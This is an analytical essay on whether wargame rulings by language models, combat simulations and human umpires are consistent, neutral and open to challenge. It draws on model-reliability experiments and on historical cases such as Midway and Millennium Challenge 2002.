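The rules round the target and keep it between 1 and 20. Each point in the action's favour adds 1 to the roll and each point against it subtracts 1, up to 3 either way. The player's resources can change the roll further. In the earlier example, the claimed 60 per cent chance gives a target of (100 − 60) / 5 + 1, or 9, so a roll of 10 with 2 added succeeded. The same roll of 10 fell short of the 12 that Gemini 3.1 Pro set when ruling freely.

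Any roll from 7 to 11 would have succeeded under the rules, which gave the action a 70 per cent chance, and failed under Gemini, which gave it 45 per cent. Those rolls cover 5 of the die's 20 faces, or 25 per cent, which equals the gap between the two odds. So the share of outcomes that change between two sets of rulings roughly measures how far apart their odds are on average.

Under the semi-rigid method, a language model starts from the rulebook's target and may adjust the numbers within limits if it gives a reason. Under the free method, it receives the same information but sets the target itself and does not take the player's claimed odds as given. The panel has four judges that use the free method, each from a different developer: Anthropic's Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6.

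The panel takes the median of its members' odds, because targets alone can overstate how much the judges disagree. In one case the four judges set targets of 11, 12, 14 and 17 but also added 3, 6, 3 and 9 to the roll, so the chances of success were 65, 75, 50 and 65 per cent, with a median of 65.

Six weeks after the first runs, Epstein gave Opus 5 and Gemini the same actions and rolls again. The table shows how many outcomes changed between runs and how many differed between the two models.

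| | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Opus 5 reversed about 11 of the 378 outcomes under the semi-rigid method and about 60 under the free method. By the reasoning above, its free odds moved by roughly 16 percentage points between runs, or about three faces of the die. Opus 5's free rulings were less consistent than its semi-rigid ones in all nine games. Gemini's were less consistent in six and equally consistent in the other three. Epstein had expected a judge that starts from a rulebook number to vary less, so the size of the difference is the useful result.

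Opus 5 kept the rulebook's target in only 16.4 per cent of its rulings under the semi-rigid method, so copying the rulebook doesn't explain why it was so consistent. Gemini kept the target in 92.9 per cent and still reversed itself more often. Because the two models differed this much under the same instructions, a designer who tells players that a game uses semi-rigid adjudication has told them little about how much of each ruling comes from the rules.

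Much of the disagreement between the two models in the last row of the table comes from inconsistency rather than different views. Two judges with the same underlying views would still disagree at about the average of their individual reversal rates, which is about 4 per cent for semi-rigid rulings and 15 per cent for free ones. Replacing the model added only about 3 percentage points to that average under either method, and nine games are too few to be sure that this gap is real. If Blue disputes a free ruling and a second model disagrees with the first, Blue may have learned only that free rulings vary.

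These percentages describe ordinary use of the models. Epstein left their randomness settings at the defaults, and the developers may have changed the models between the two runs. Each model also saw its own earlier rulings from the same game, so a different ruling early on could have influenced later ones. With other settings, the models might have been more consistent.

Inconsistency also accounts for much of the difference between the free judges and the rulebook. Opus 5's free rulings differed from the rulebook outcome on 12.4 per cent of actions. When two runs of the same judge produce opposite outcomes, exactly one contradicts the rules, so a reversal rate of 15.9 per cent accounts for about 7.9 of the 12.4 points. The remaining 4.5 points reflect a steadier disagreement with the rulebook.

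That disagreement isn't necessarily a fault. The exercise's rules accept the player's claim without checking it, so a player who exaggerates gets an easier target. In professional wargames, rigid rules normally use odds from data that the player can't influence.

### Different winners, similar totals

Under the rules, 271 of the 378 actions succeeded (72 per cent), and under the panel 279 did (74 per cent). These similar rates understate the panel's effect, because it changed 40 outcomes and most of the changes cancelled out.

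| | Success under the panel | Failure under the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Success under the rules | 255 | 16 |
| Failure under the rules | 24 | 83 |

Differences between rulings that cancel out in the overall success rate could still decide who wins a wargame. Suppose Red attacks Blue's destroyer while Blue attacks Red's submarine. One adjudicator rules that only Red's attack succeeds, so Blue loses its destroyer. Another rules that only Blue's attack succeeds, so Red loses its submarine. The success rate is 50 per cent under both adjudicators.

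A success rate can still show that an adjudicator is generally harsh or lenient. When Opus 5 applied the semi-rigid method in the version that Epstein re-ran, it changed 19 outcomes, 16 of them from success to failure. Successes fell by a net 13, which a designer might well notice.

Epstein also checked whether the changes affected four findings that the exercise had published. One was that the next generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work. This happened in six of the nine games under the rules, eight under Gemini with either method and all nine under the panel. On the second run, it happened in one more game under the semi-rigid Opus 5 and in fewer games under the other three combinations of model and method. This finding depended on only 15 rulings, while another, that the players adopt a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190. That finding held in all nine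 games on every adjudicator's first run and in eight games on one of the second runs.

Epstein suggests that conclusions resting on few rulings are easier to overturn. This is plausible, but four findings are too few to establish it, and the one that rested on the fewest rulings, 11, never changed by more than one game. Still, a wargame's conclusions could be vulnerable in this way. If a report says that decoys saved the destroyer in eight games out of nine, the claim may rest on a single ruling in each game.

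Neither disagreement within the panel nor its members' stated confidence showed players which rulings to doubt. Epstein had predicted that the panel would depart from the rules more often when its members' odds were far apart. The panel changed 9 per cent of outcomes when the odds were close together and 10.5 per cent when they were furthest apart, with almost no correlation overall. Members could say that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 individual rulings, and their stated confidence never fell below 0.56 out of 1. Epstein didn't run the panel twice, so its consistency is unknown.

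### Consistent rulings can be wrong

The rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it would be even if its odds were badly wrong. If an action has one correct chance of success, the same roll can't correctly produce two opposite outcomes, so one of each pair of conflicting rulings must be wrong. A free judge with a reversal rate of 15.9 per cent must therefore be wrong at least about 8 per cent of the time on average, and possibly far more often. A low reversal rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since it could make the same mistake every time.

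Epstein makes no claim about accuracy, because the exercise has no right answers and no human umpires ruled on the same actions. The experiment also had no human players, so it can't show whether anyone would have noticed the reversals. The results come from a single exercise, and Epstein founded the consultancy that built it and could profit from wider use of these methods.

Accuracy is easier to test in games with published rules. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on a horror role-playing game in which risky actions require a dice roll and routine ones don't. For each action, the model had to decide whether the player needed to roll. The researchers compared its decisions with answers that experienced players had checked. On average, the models let the player succeed without a required roll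 9.26 per cent of the time. The equivalent error in a wargame would be ruling that Blue's decoys worked without consulting any odds.

A model's errors can run almost entirely in one direction. GPT-5.4 skipped 21.2 per cent of the required rolls but never demanded an unnecessary one. Its overall error rate was 18.2 per cent, higher than the older GPT-5's 14.3 per cent, while the later GPT-5.5 had a rate of only 7.2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, had an error rate of 3.1 per cent. A game designer therefore can't assume that one model's test results apply to its successor, or that a newer model will be more accurate.

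These rates don't transfer directly to wargames. In three-quarters of the test cases, the player's wording made the action sound safer or easier than it was. Models made more mistakes on those cases, so the average probably overstates errors on plainly worded orders. But Chen and colleagues used only cases on which experienced game masters agreed, and asked the models for one decision at a time from a short summary. Wargame umpires also have to rule on disputed cases, set the odds and work out the consequences.

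Players' opinions of a machine's rulings are a weaker test of accuracy. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) had nine experienced role-players try an automated game master that used a second language model to check whether each action was allowed. The system rejected at least one action by every player. Six players thought the rejections were more or less legitimate and three didn't. Eight reported strange behaviour, and five felt the system generally failed to understand what they were trying to do.

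Berlaimont and colleagues conclude that their system can follow the rules because players viewed its rejections largely favourably. But players see when the system stops them and may not notice when it allows something it should have stopped, which was the error Chen and colleagues found most often in GPT-5.4. The game master also used older and mostly small models, including GPT-4o-mini, so current models may not share its weaknesses. With only nine players, one changed opinion would move any of the results by 11 percentage points.

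*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 works on AI in wargames, reports that researchers have no standard way to test a model over a whole wargame with human participants. It classifies games by how much freedom the players and the adjudicator each have. In chess, neither has much. In the board game Diplomacy, players can negotiate however they like, but fixed rules determine what happens to their armies, so a researcher can easily check the results. In matrix games and most role-playing games, both have a lot of freedom, and researchers can often check a ruling only against expert opinion.

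Since language models improved, research has shifted sharply towards open-ended games, where rulings are hardest to check. Trials with experts are expensive, and Matlin and colleagues warn that using another language model to check rulings introduces its own systematic errors. They also point out that language models can lose track of long texts and respond very differently to small changes in their instructions. In a three-day wargame, a model that loses track might rule on Monday that Blue's destroyer has been sunk and then let it fire on Wednesday, an error that a test of single rulings would miss.

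### The missing human figures

A free judge that reverses 14 to 16 per cent of its outcomes might still be more consistent than human umpires. No published study appears to have given umpires the same wargame moves twice and counted how many outcomes changed, though one may exist that is hard to find or not public. Chen and colleagues left persuasion and intimidation out of their test because human game masters differ so much in how they rule on them. This suggests that people are inconsistent too, but it gives no rate to compare with the machines'.

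Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' rulings. This would be a useful start, but the sample is small. If an umpire and a model agreed on 34 of the 40, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 95 per cent. Agreement also wouldn't prove that either was right, since the model could have learned wargamers' mistaken beliefs about conflict.

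Re-testing people is harder than re-running software. An umpire may remember the destroyer and repeat the first ruling to stay consistent, whereas a language model retains nothing from the first test except any record the experimenter supplies. Researchers would have to wait several weeks before re-testing umpires and mix the repeated moves with new ones. They would also need to give the umpires and the model the same information. A human umpire in a free game normally knows the whole situation, but Epstein's judges received only the scenario, the action and its supporting facts, the player's resources and their own earlier rulings.

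In an ordinary game, nobody sees either kind of inconsistency, because the umpire or the model rules once and play moves on. Machines make it quicker to check. AFCEA, a defence trade association, reports that GenWar Sim, a Johns Hopkins system that combines a language model with simulation, can adjudicate in about a minute. With a tool that fast, a game director could run an important ruling ten times on the same die roll before announcing it. If the destroyer sank in five runs and survived in the other five, the director would know not to rely on any single run. If it sank in all ten, the model might still be making the same mistake each time, so someone would have to check its figures for the missile.

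## Whether a machine's ruling is neutral

People who call a combat model's ruling neutral may mean that the model is consistent, that it favours neither side, that its odds are right on average, or that the ruling doesn't rest on any choice a reasonable person could dispute. A model can be neutral in one of these ways and fail in another. For example, a model that sinks Blue's destroyer in all ten runs is consistent, but it may still favour Red.

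Suppose a model overstates every missile's chance of hitting by 20 percentage points, whoever fires it. Its makers favoured neither side and it gives like cases the same odds, but the odds are wrong. The error also helps Red if Red relies on missiles and Blue relies on ships. Now suppose the model overstates the chances of Red's missiles by 10 points and understates those of Blue's by 10. If both sides fire equally often, the model is right on average, but every error favours Red. Dice rulings also depend on odds that someone chose. A language model may have no stake in who wins and still rule differently on the same action a few weeks later, as Epstein found.

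Players who call a computer neutral probably mean that it has no side to favour. That is usually true, but they can't infer from that whether the computer's figures are right or who chose them.

The case for concern about machine adjudicators has four premises:

1. Whoever adjudicates a game shapes it at least as much as any player does.
2. A model's rulings depend on its makers' choices.
3. Players can't see those choices in the software.
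4. Precise numbers and good graphics make people trust the results more than they should.

If all four premises are true, players and sponsors will tend to mistake somebody's disputable choices for facts about war. The premises come from writers with different concerns, and some are better supported than others.

### The adjudicator as the dominant player

Stephen Downes-Martin of the U.S. Naval War College argued in a 2011 conference paper that adjudicators are often the dominant players in a game. They decide what could happen after a move, which of those outcomes occurs, and what each side hears about it. In a 2013 article, he blamed unreliable games partly on the mistaken belief that adjudicators are "impartial controllers".

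Downes-Martin makes an exception for traditional battles of attrition, where physics and the records of past fighting limit what an adjudicator can plausibly rule. He contrasts these with an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. Nobody has fought one, so the adjudicators know no more than the players about how it would go and have to invent the rules as they play. He adds that senior people tend to be overconfident, but he relies on general psychological research and cites no test of adjudicators.

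All of this is about human adjudicators. A combat model that calculates missile hits handles a kind of problem he thinks has good rules. Its makers also set the figures before the game, so they couldn't adjust them later to rescue a losing side. A language model ruling on a political crisis fits his description much better. It generates the possible outcomes, picks one and writes the players' news, and it has no more past nuclear wars to learn from than a human expert. The premise is therefore strong for language models in strategic games and weaker for combat models in tactical ones. In both cases, the adjudicator's power to decide a game doesn't show that it used that power to help one side.

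Downes-Martin wants analysts to study the adjudicators' decisions as well as the players'. The college's 2009 nuclear wargame followed another of his recommendations by comparing the messages each side meant to send with what the other side understood, but the analysts didn't study the adjudicators in the same way.

### One number in a missile salvo

A short calculation shows how much a modeller's choice can matter. Red fires 40 missiles at four Blue ships. The missiles are 80 per cent reliable, so the model counts 32 working ones. Each ship can stop a certain number, and two hits sink a ship. The model then uses this formula, keeping the answer between zero and four:

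ships lost = (missiles fired × reliability − ships × missiles each ship stops) / hits needed to sink a ship

| Missiles each ship stops | Missiles stopped in total | Hits | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Honest analysts could easily disagree about whether a ship would stop six missiles or eight in a battle that nobody has fought. Whether Blue's fleet survives depends on the number chosen, even though an analyst who settles on seven isn't trying to help either side and the model applies the figure to every ship.

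The reliability figure matters just as much. If each ship stops seven missiles, Blue loses no ships at 70 per cent reliability and all four at 90 per cent.

The formula also contains a less obvious choice, because dividing the four hits in the middle row by two assumes that they land in pairs. If one missile hits each ship, none sinks. If each hit is equally likely to strike any of the four ships, Blue loses about one ship on average. The modeller must also decide whether the software draws the number of working missiles at random or always uses 32. With random draws, the figures in the middle row lead Blue to lose no ships about 9 per cent of the time and all four about 8 per cent of the time.

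Figures that look technical can include guesses about people. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, imagines an antiship missile that is about 99 per cent reliable mechanically but has only an 80 per cent chance of hitting. The 19-point difference covers factors such as operators' mistakes and brilliant manoeuvring by the target. A modeller who applied this 80 per cent to a salvo, and then included dodged missiles among those the ships stop, would count the dodging twice.

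Many choices in past wargames now look wrong. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, cites guidance for umpires in British rules from 1896 that a frontal cavalry attack on artillery would bring the cavalry heavy losses but "should not be considered impracticable". The U.S. Naval War College's 1936 rules and scenarios gave aircraft a minor role and left out the long range of Japan's best torpedo, which American intelligence didn't know about. Curry still considers such games useful and warns against judging the college's games by their rules alone.

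Human umpires applied those rules from paper, so their rulings also depended on disputable choices. The same is true of every adjudicator that works from rules or data. Moving the rules into software mainly changes who can see the choices.

### What players can see

Brynen argues that putting a game's rules into code can keep players from understanding why something happened and makes them less able to question the model behind it. In the salvo, a Blue player with a printed rulebook can find the figure of seven and object to it, while a player looking at a screen may not know the figure exists.

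This contrast is less sharp in practice. A rulebook may say how many missiles a ship stops without giving the reason, and an umpire may never write down an estimate. Somebody with a simulation's source code and data could find the figure, but few players would have the access or the time. A language model is harder to inspect because nobody entered such a figure. Players can ask it to explain a ruling, but the explanation may not describe what produced it.

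Players don't necessarily accept rulings from a model whose workings they can't see. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), which draws on the experience of game designers at CNA and the Naval War College, describes two opposite problems with such models. Players who see a result they believe is wrong may stop trusting even an accurate model, while the controllers who run the game may trust a model too much because they don't know its limits. The paper doesn't estimate how common either problem is. If this is right, the excessive trust that worries Compton and colleagues may be more likely among controllers than among players.

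Weuve and colleagues also warn against using a model for something its makers never intended. For example, designers might build a simple model of air combat for a game about logistics, where its errors hardly matter, and later reuse it in a game about air combat. A rough guess that was harmless in the first game could decide the outcome of the second, and the new controllers may not know it was a guess.

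### Detail and authority

The best-known criticism of military models is that their builders put impressive technology on weak foundations. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), written after a workshop of people who had built and used such models, criticized the Defense Department and most modellers for caring too much about computing power, communications and displays, and too little about whether the models were right.

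Sponsors reportedly preferred detailed models whether or not a study needed the detail. But every added detail requires more figures, many of them uncertain, and some detailed models predicted loss rates far above any in history. Organisations might accept a new model because it produced the same answers as the old one in less time, or because it agreed with the impressions of the most senior relevant officer. In the second case, players who accept the computer's ruling are deferring to that officer without knowing it.

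Brynen draws on this work to argue that people may take a simulation's technical sophistication as proof that its model is correct. He quotes the wargaming historian Matthew Caffrey's warning about getting "the wrong answer faster and with more persuasive graphics".

Davis and Blumenthal were well placed to see these problems, but they relied on examples from their own experience. The examples show what organisations bought and approved, but it would take an experiment to show that players believe a ruling more when it comes with better graphics.

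The criticism is old and still disputed. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) raised it again, and three analysts published a partial rebuttal the following year, according to The Dupuy Institute. Davis and Blumenthal wanted the armed forces to keep using models, but to explore uncertain knowledge with them and stop treating them as "answer machines".

### The case for the machine

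Human umpires also make choices and have biases, and a computer may make both easier to control. Writing in Halldale, Georgios Floros, a retired Greek vice admiral who now advises a wargame software company, defends digital wargames. He asks what criteria a human umpire uses to decide whether the last missile hit a frigate. He says digital systems "don't play favorites" because they calculate outcomes from documented parameters and statistical models.

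This is a serious argument even though Floros's employer sells such systems. An umpire can sink one admiral's ship and spare another's without giving a reason. Someone who wants a combat model to do the same normally has to change a figure, which may affect every ship of that type and can leave a record. A critic can also rerun the salvo with six, seven and eight missiles stopped to show how much the result depends on that number, but can't rerun an umpire's judgment with just one belief changed. Floros adds that repeating a game many times shows whether a result was likely or a fluke, which a single umpired game can't.

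Some of the critics' own points support this reply. The overconfident adjudicators in Downes-Martin's paper are human, and Brynen accepts that umpires may bring their own biases to a game.

But the reply only works if somebody documents the parameters and somebody else reads the documents. Davis and Blumenthal complained that nobody could find a current documented basis for the scores analysts used to compare the strength of army divisions. Players may not look for one if they are as slow to suspect a machine of bias as some participants in the civilian experiments were. Rerunning a model also tests only the figures someone thinks to change. The reply is weaker still for a language model that rules freely, since its makers can't publish a table of the odds it will use.

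### The carriers at Midway

Floros's example of a bad human ruling comes from the wargame that Japanese commanders held before the Battle of Midway. He says a high-ranking umpire returned a sunken carrier to the game, and Japan went on to lose the real battle.

The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by curator Rob Doane, gives a fuller account of the wargame held aboard the battleship Yamato in May 1942. The player commanding the American forces sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink Akagi and Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, which saved Akagi. Kaga stayed sunk but reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships.

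Doane thinks Ugaki had a good reason to change the result, even though the episode seems to support using an adjudicator that admirals can't overrule. In the real battle, dive bombers did the damage to the Japanese carriers. B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on them and hit nothing, because high-altitude bombers couldn't hit a fast-moving warship.

A computer with the same odds as the umpire would have sunk both carriers on the same roll. It would have favoured neither navy and treated similar cases the same way, but its odds would have greatly overstated the effectiveness of high-altitude bombing. Ugaki may have wanted to protect the plan and still have made the more accurate ruling about those bombers. But his ruling didn't show that the carriers were safe from other kinds of attack, and the accuracy of B-17s can't explain why Kaga came back into the game.

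The incident may not have happened this way. No records of the game survive, and the story comes from one witness, the naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida, who published his account in 1951. Historians have found several errors in Fuchida's other claims, including his claim that he attended the Japanese surrender. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, an official American history, gives a different version, in which the player commanding the American side did what the American admiral later did in the battle, and the umpire ruled it "impossible" and restored the Japanese losses. The story is too uncertain to show that a computer would have judged better.

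### The ships of Millennium Challenge

Millennium Challenge 2002 is better documented, and in it both people and computers ruled on the same attack. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran the $250 million exercise to assess a new way of fighting called "rapid decisive operations". It involved more than 13,500 people and combined simulated battles with live training.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a country resembling Iraq or Iran. He expected Blue to attack, so he struck first. According to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Red's missiles sank 19 American ships within ten minutes, including an aircraft carrier. The exercise staff then brought most of them back.

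Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, describes how several adjudicators dealt with the attack. The simulations supplied the hits, and a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged the damage to each ship. The exercise's control group then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper says the group based its figures on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

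So far, this supports Floros, because people changed a result that they found inconvenient. But the simulations also had faults. Staff later discovered that in the linked models, some of Blue's missiles couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. This fault unintentionally favoured Red. The naval expert removed every hit from an air-launched missile and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship.

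Another fault favoured Blue. In the exercise, its ships fired 67 more interceptors at ballistic missiles than the navy would have had, even if it had received the first 50 a year early. Van Riper warned that "absolutely no conclusions" should be drawn from Blue's success against ballistic missiles.

The command had sensible reasons to bring the ships back. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog post, quotes General Peter Pace's argument that if a Blue force killed on the first day stayed dead, the next 13 days would be wasted. Micah Zenko, an expert on wargames, told Jones that the live exercises couldn't have gone ahead realistically without the carrier group. The blog post also says the fleet wouldn't normally have been where Red attacked it. Van Riper's report partly supports this, since the control group had let Blue's ships reach the Gulf before play began.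 But the control group had also forbidden Red to attack them on the way, so the arrangement hurt both sides.

Refloating a fleet so that training can continue need not mislead anyone, but it becomes a problem when the organisers then use Blue's success as evidence for the concept they are testing. Van Riper reports that from 29 July the exercise director and Blue's senior adviser set the main battlefield conditions in the simulations. In a message that day, the control staff said they were "aligning numbers on the objectives" to set the ratio of forces. Someone who later looked only at the simulation could have mistaken those numbers for the results of combat.

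This weakens the claim that computers are impartial. Ugaki had to overrule the dice in front of other officers, whereas staff with access to a simulation can change its inputs unseen and present the result as the computer's. A log of those changes would help only if someone outside the control group could read it.

Van Riper was not a neutral witness, since the control group had taken away his victory and much of his freedom of action. But Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that U.S. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its own review that Red's free play was limited to produce a Blue win. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nevertheless described the exercise as the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its concepts so far.

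### What happens when people mistake a ruling for a neutral one

Players on both sides can learn false lessons from a model that favours neither. Davis and Blumenthal describe wargames that divided the map into large hexagons and assigned each one the average terrain of its area. The average could hide a passable valley through mountains, so officers "learned" that nobody could get through. From other games they also wrongly learned that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models understated the effects of surprise and fast manoeuvre.

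Davis and Blumenthal don't say how many officers believed these lessons or acted on them. When the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait in November 1990, they write, most analysts' models still concentrated on American defence. Davis and Blumenthal assumed, but did not know, that the commanders planning the operation had run more realistic wargames with human players.

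Analysts can also report a fault in the game as a finding about war. Rubel calls such faults game artefacts. Examples include an umpire reading a result from the wrong table and a computer display showing a Red unit in the wrong place. Rubel warns against excusing these errors as the "fog of war", the normal confusion of battle, because the designers didn't intend them to represent anything.

Comparing several games doesn't necessarily expose an artefact. Rubel imagines two games in which Red sinks several ships of the same new type. One game is about those ships and models their defences carefully. The other is about command and control, and its umpires have no need to get the sinkings right. An analyst might conclude from the two games that the type is vulnerable, but the second game adds little evidence to the first, even if a computer calculated the losses in both.

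Sometimes technology gets the credit for what human adjudicators did. In the Naval War College's Global game in 2000, Blue's commanders used networked computers to make decisions quickly, struck first and won a crushing victory. The organisers concluded that the speed the network allowed was very valuable. But according to Rubel, the game's directors had pressed the small cell of experts playing the national leadership to make quick, aggressive decisions. A real government might have taken much longer, so he considers the conclusion invalid.

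Sponsors who see only the conclusions have the least chance of noticing such problems. Rubel says that people have little incentive to criticise a game in which their organisation has invested heavily, and that organisational politics too often determines whether a game counts as a success. Presenting estimates without their uncertainty makes this worse. In 1989, NATO policymakers asked how far they could cut their forces before they had too few to cover the front. Davis and Blumenthal report that analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and that the presenters didn't at first discuss the uncertainty or mention that the analyses disagreed. A policymaker who heard only one of those briefings could have taken its figure as settled.

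The same could happen with the missile salvo. A sponsor who hears that Blue loses two of its four ships may decide to buy more interceptors without learning that the same model would have shown Blue losing none if somebody had entered eight instead of seven.

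## Keeping rulings open to challenge

A ruling is contestable to the degree that players can see the figures behind it, have the standing and time to object, and have someone in the game with the power to change the result. A Blue player who believes that each ship would stop eight missiles, when the model uses seven, needs all three to get the ruling changed.

A game can easily explain its rulings, allow them to be reversed, or give players a practical chance to object without doing all three. Suppose the software shows Blue the whole calculation that sank its destroyer, but the game director has announced that the computer's results will stand. Blue knows what is wrong but cannot get it corrected. In another game, the director is willing to reverse a bad ruling, but players see only the words "destroyer sunk", so Blue can complain but cannot point to a mistake. In a third, the reason is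 on the screen and the umpire can change the result, but the next move starts in three minutes and the captain who spotted the error would have to contradict an admiral.

A ruling is contestable only if a good objection can change it. Having a say is not enough, though it can make a decision feel fairer even when it changes nothing.

A Cold War game shows what can go wrong when players can't challenge a ruling. Burns and colleagues summarise a talk by the political scientist Reid Pauly, who studied the records of games in which senior American officials faced nuclear crises. The officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. One of the few exceptions was a team playing the Soviet Union, which had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency order but never got the chance to give the order itself. Someone at the talk suggested that the control team should have asked the players whether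 they still wanted the strike. The players said that with more time to discuss it, they might not have used the weapons. A count of nuclear strikes across these games would include this one, though it may reflect how the control team handled the order more than what the players wanted.

### Stated reasons and confidence

The simplest safeguard is to attach a reason and a level of confidence to each ruling. Epstein cites a British handbook on influence wargaming that calls for both. A useful reason includes something a player can check. For example, "Two ships sank because each ship stopped seven missiles; with eight, none would have sunk" gives Blue a figure to dispute, while "Red's attack was better coordinated" does not.

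Reasons given after a ruling may come too late to help players decide well. Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do…”*, argue that players need to know the rules before they choose a move. They say a director may change the rules between turns but must tell the players before their next decision, or the results will seem arbitrary and discourage them. They offer no data, but their argument points to a problem with language models that rule freely, which have no rules to publish and need not follow on turn three the reasons they gave on turn two. A designer could treat those reasons as precedents, so that if decoys halved the salvo on turn two, they do so again on turn three unless the adjudicator says what has changed.

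There is little evidence that giving players reasons helps them catch mistakes. James Moorhouse, an Australian wargamer, writes in Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) that a team loses its players quickly if it can't explain why a machine playing Red made a move. This is one practitioner's experience, and it concerns moves more than rulings. Epstein's software has an option that shows players the adjudicator's reasoning and allows one rebuttal before the die roll, but the scripted players in the experiment couldn't respond. Stated confidence performed poorly in the experiment, since no model output ever expressed uncertainty.

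A fluent explanation may also persuade players to accept a wrong ruling. Nobody seems to have tested this in a wargame, but in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who also saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications overrode its wrong advice less often. A language model can probably write a convincing explanation whether the destroyer sinks or survives. Asking it to state what would have reversed the ruling, as in the example with eight missiles, might reduce the risk by giving players a specific claim to dispute.

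Giving reasons for rulings also takes time, and the umpires in a game as large as Global 14B have little to spare. A language model could write the reasons far faster, but the players would still have to read them.

### A human who confirms or overrides

A game can give a model several degrees of authority. The model may supply a number to an umpire who makes the ruling, draft a ruling that takes effect only if the umpire approves it, issue a ruling that stands unless the umpire objects, or rule alone. If the model rules that a destroyer has sunk while the umpire is too busy to review the ruling, play waits if approval is required, but the ruling stands if the umpire only has a veto.

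Moorhouse thinks AI often drafts a decent ruling. But he argues that when a senior player disagrees in front of everyone, someone with the standing to decide has to make the ruling and defend it. His argument is mainly about authority, and it would hold even if the model were more accurate than the umpire.

Umpires may defer to the machine too. Skitka's students followed wrong prompts even though the correct readings were in front of them, and an umpire with dozens of drafts to approve has less chance to check each one than they did. Even an umpire who checks every draft can add more errors than they remove. In a hypothetical case, a model drafts 200 rulings, and the umpire corrects half of its mistakes but spoils 5 per cent of its sound rulings. If the model made fewer than 18 mistakes, the umpire's changes would increase the total number of errors.

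| | Model wrong 10% of the time | Model wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 4 |
| Mistakes the umpire corrects | 10 | 2 |
| Sound drafts the umpire spoils | 9 | 10 |
| Wrong rulings after review | 19 | 12 |

The umpire barely improves the weaker model's rulings and triples the number of errors in the stronger model's rulings. So as models improve, it makes less sense for umpires to second-guess every ruling. They would do better to focus on drafts that contradict the rulebook and rulings that could decide the game's conclusions.

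A game director can't tell from the number of overrides whether an umpire is paying attention. An umpire who approves all 200 of a model's draft rulings may have an excellent model or may not be reading them. The director could find out by planting a few obvious errors in the drafts, or by having the umpire rule on a random sample of moves before seeing the model's answer.

Human review could also become harder to staff. Moorhouse worries that if AI drafts every scenario, junior staff will not get the years of practice and mistakes that taught their seniors what good work looks like. The same could happen to umpires who only approve a machine's drafts.

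### Agreed procedures for overriding a simulation

Staff who run large simulations often have to change the results. *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication* (Yanoschik, 2011) gives the most detailed account of how to do this openly. It describes a U.S. Army experiment in March 2011 that involved 496 people and five linked simulations, some of which didn't work together properly. For example, the simulation used for some Air Force aircraft didn't represent individual soldiers, so it couldn't show whether those aircraft's attacks had succeeded.

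Yanoschik's procedure has six steps. Before the event, the organisers list the faults they expect, such as a pistol that destroys a tank. They appoint a team to decide requests, agree on a standard correction for each kind of fault, and set up a way to track every request. During the event, the team applies the procedure and reviews its decisions each day.

Standard corrections matter because reversing a loss raises further questions. If a minefield destroys four vehicles when it should have destroyed two, the team has to decide whether the two restored vehicles return with full fuel and ammunition or with what they had left. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to favour one side.

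Players who wanted to change a result filled in a slip with the time, the units involved and the kind of change, such as a resupply or a "magic move". The slip went through two local supervisors and the site's control staff to the central team. That team was supposed to include representatives of both sides, a technical expert on the models, an analyst, a recorder, and a leader who knew the real equipment and settled disagreements. In one sample log entry, a helicopter crashed because its operator had left the desk during a tornado warning. Staff restored the helicopter 22 minutes after the request reached the central team.

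Hearing both sides can prevent bad corrections. In another experiment at the same laboratory, a Blue player asked for 15 soldiers back because an enemy had appeared "out of nowhere" and started shooting. Red explained that its soldier had spent about four hours creeping into the position undetected. The simulation's result was correct, and an umpire who had listened only to Blue might have overruled it.

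The procedure broke down in several ways. As players learned how the system worked, they skipped the supervisors and went to the control team's room to argue their case. This meant leaving their posts while the simulation was still running, and in the room they could have seen the enemy's positions or the events staff had planned. Many slips were incomplete or made no sense. The team told the people directly involved about each decision, but had no way to tell every site. If staff restored an air-defence battery that artillery had destroyed, pilots elsewhere could have kept planning as if it were gone.

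Yanoschik's warning that improvised overrides reduce players' confidence in the model is based on experience. The experiment showed that a large event can use the procedure, but it didn't measure confidence or compare the procedure with improvised decisions, so it doesn't show that players trust the results more.

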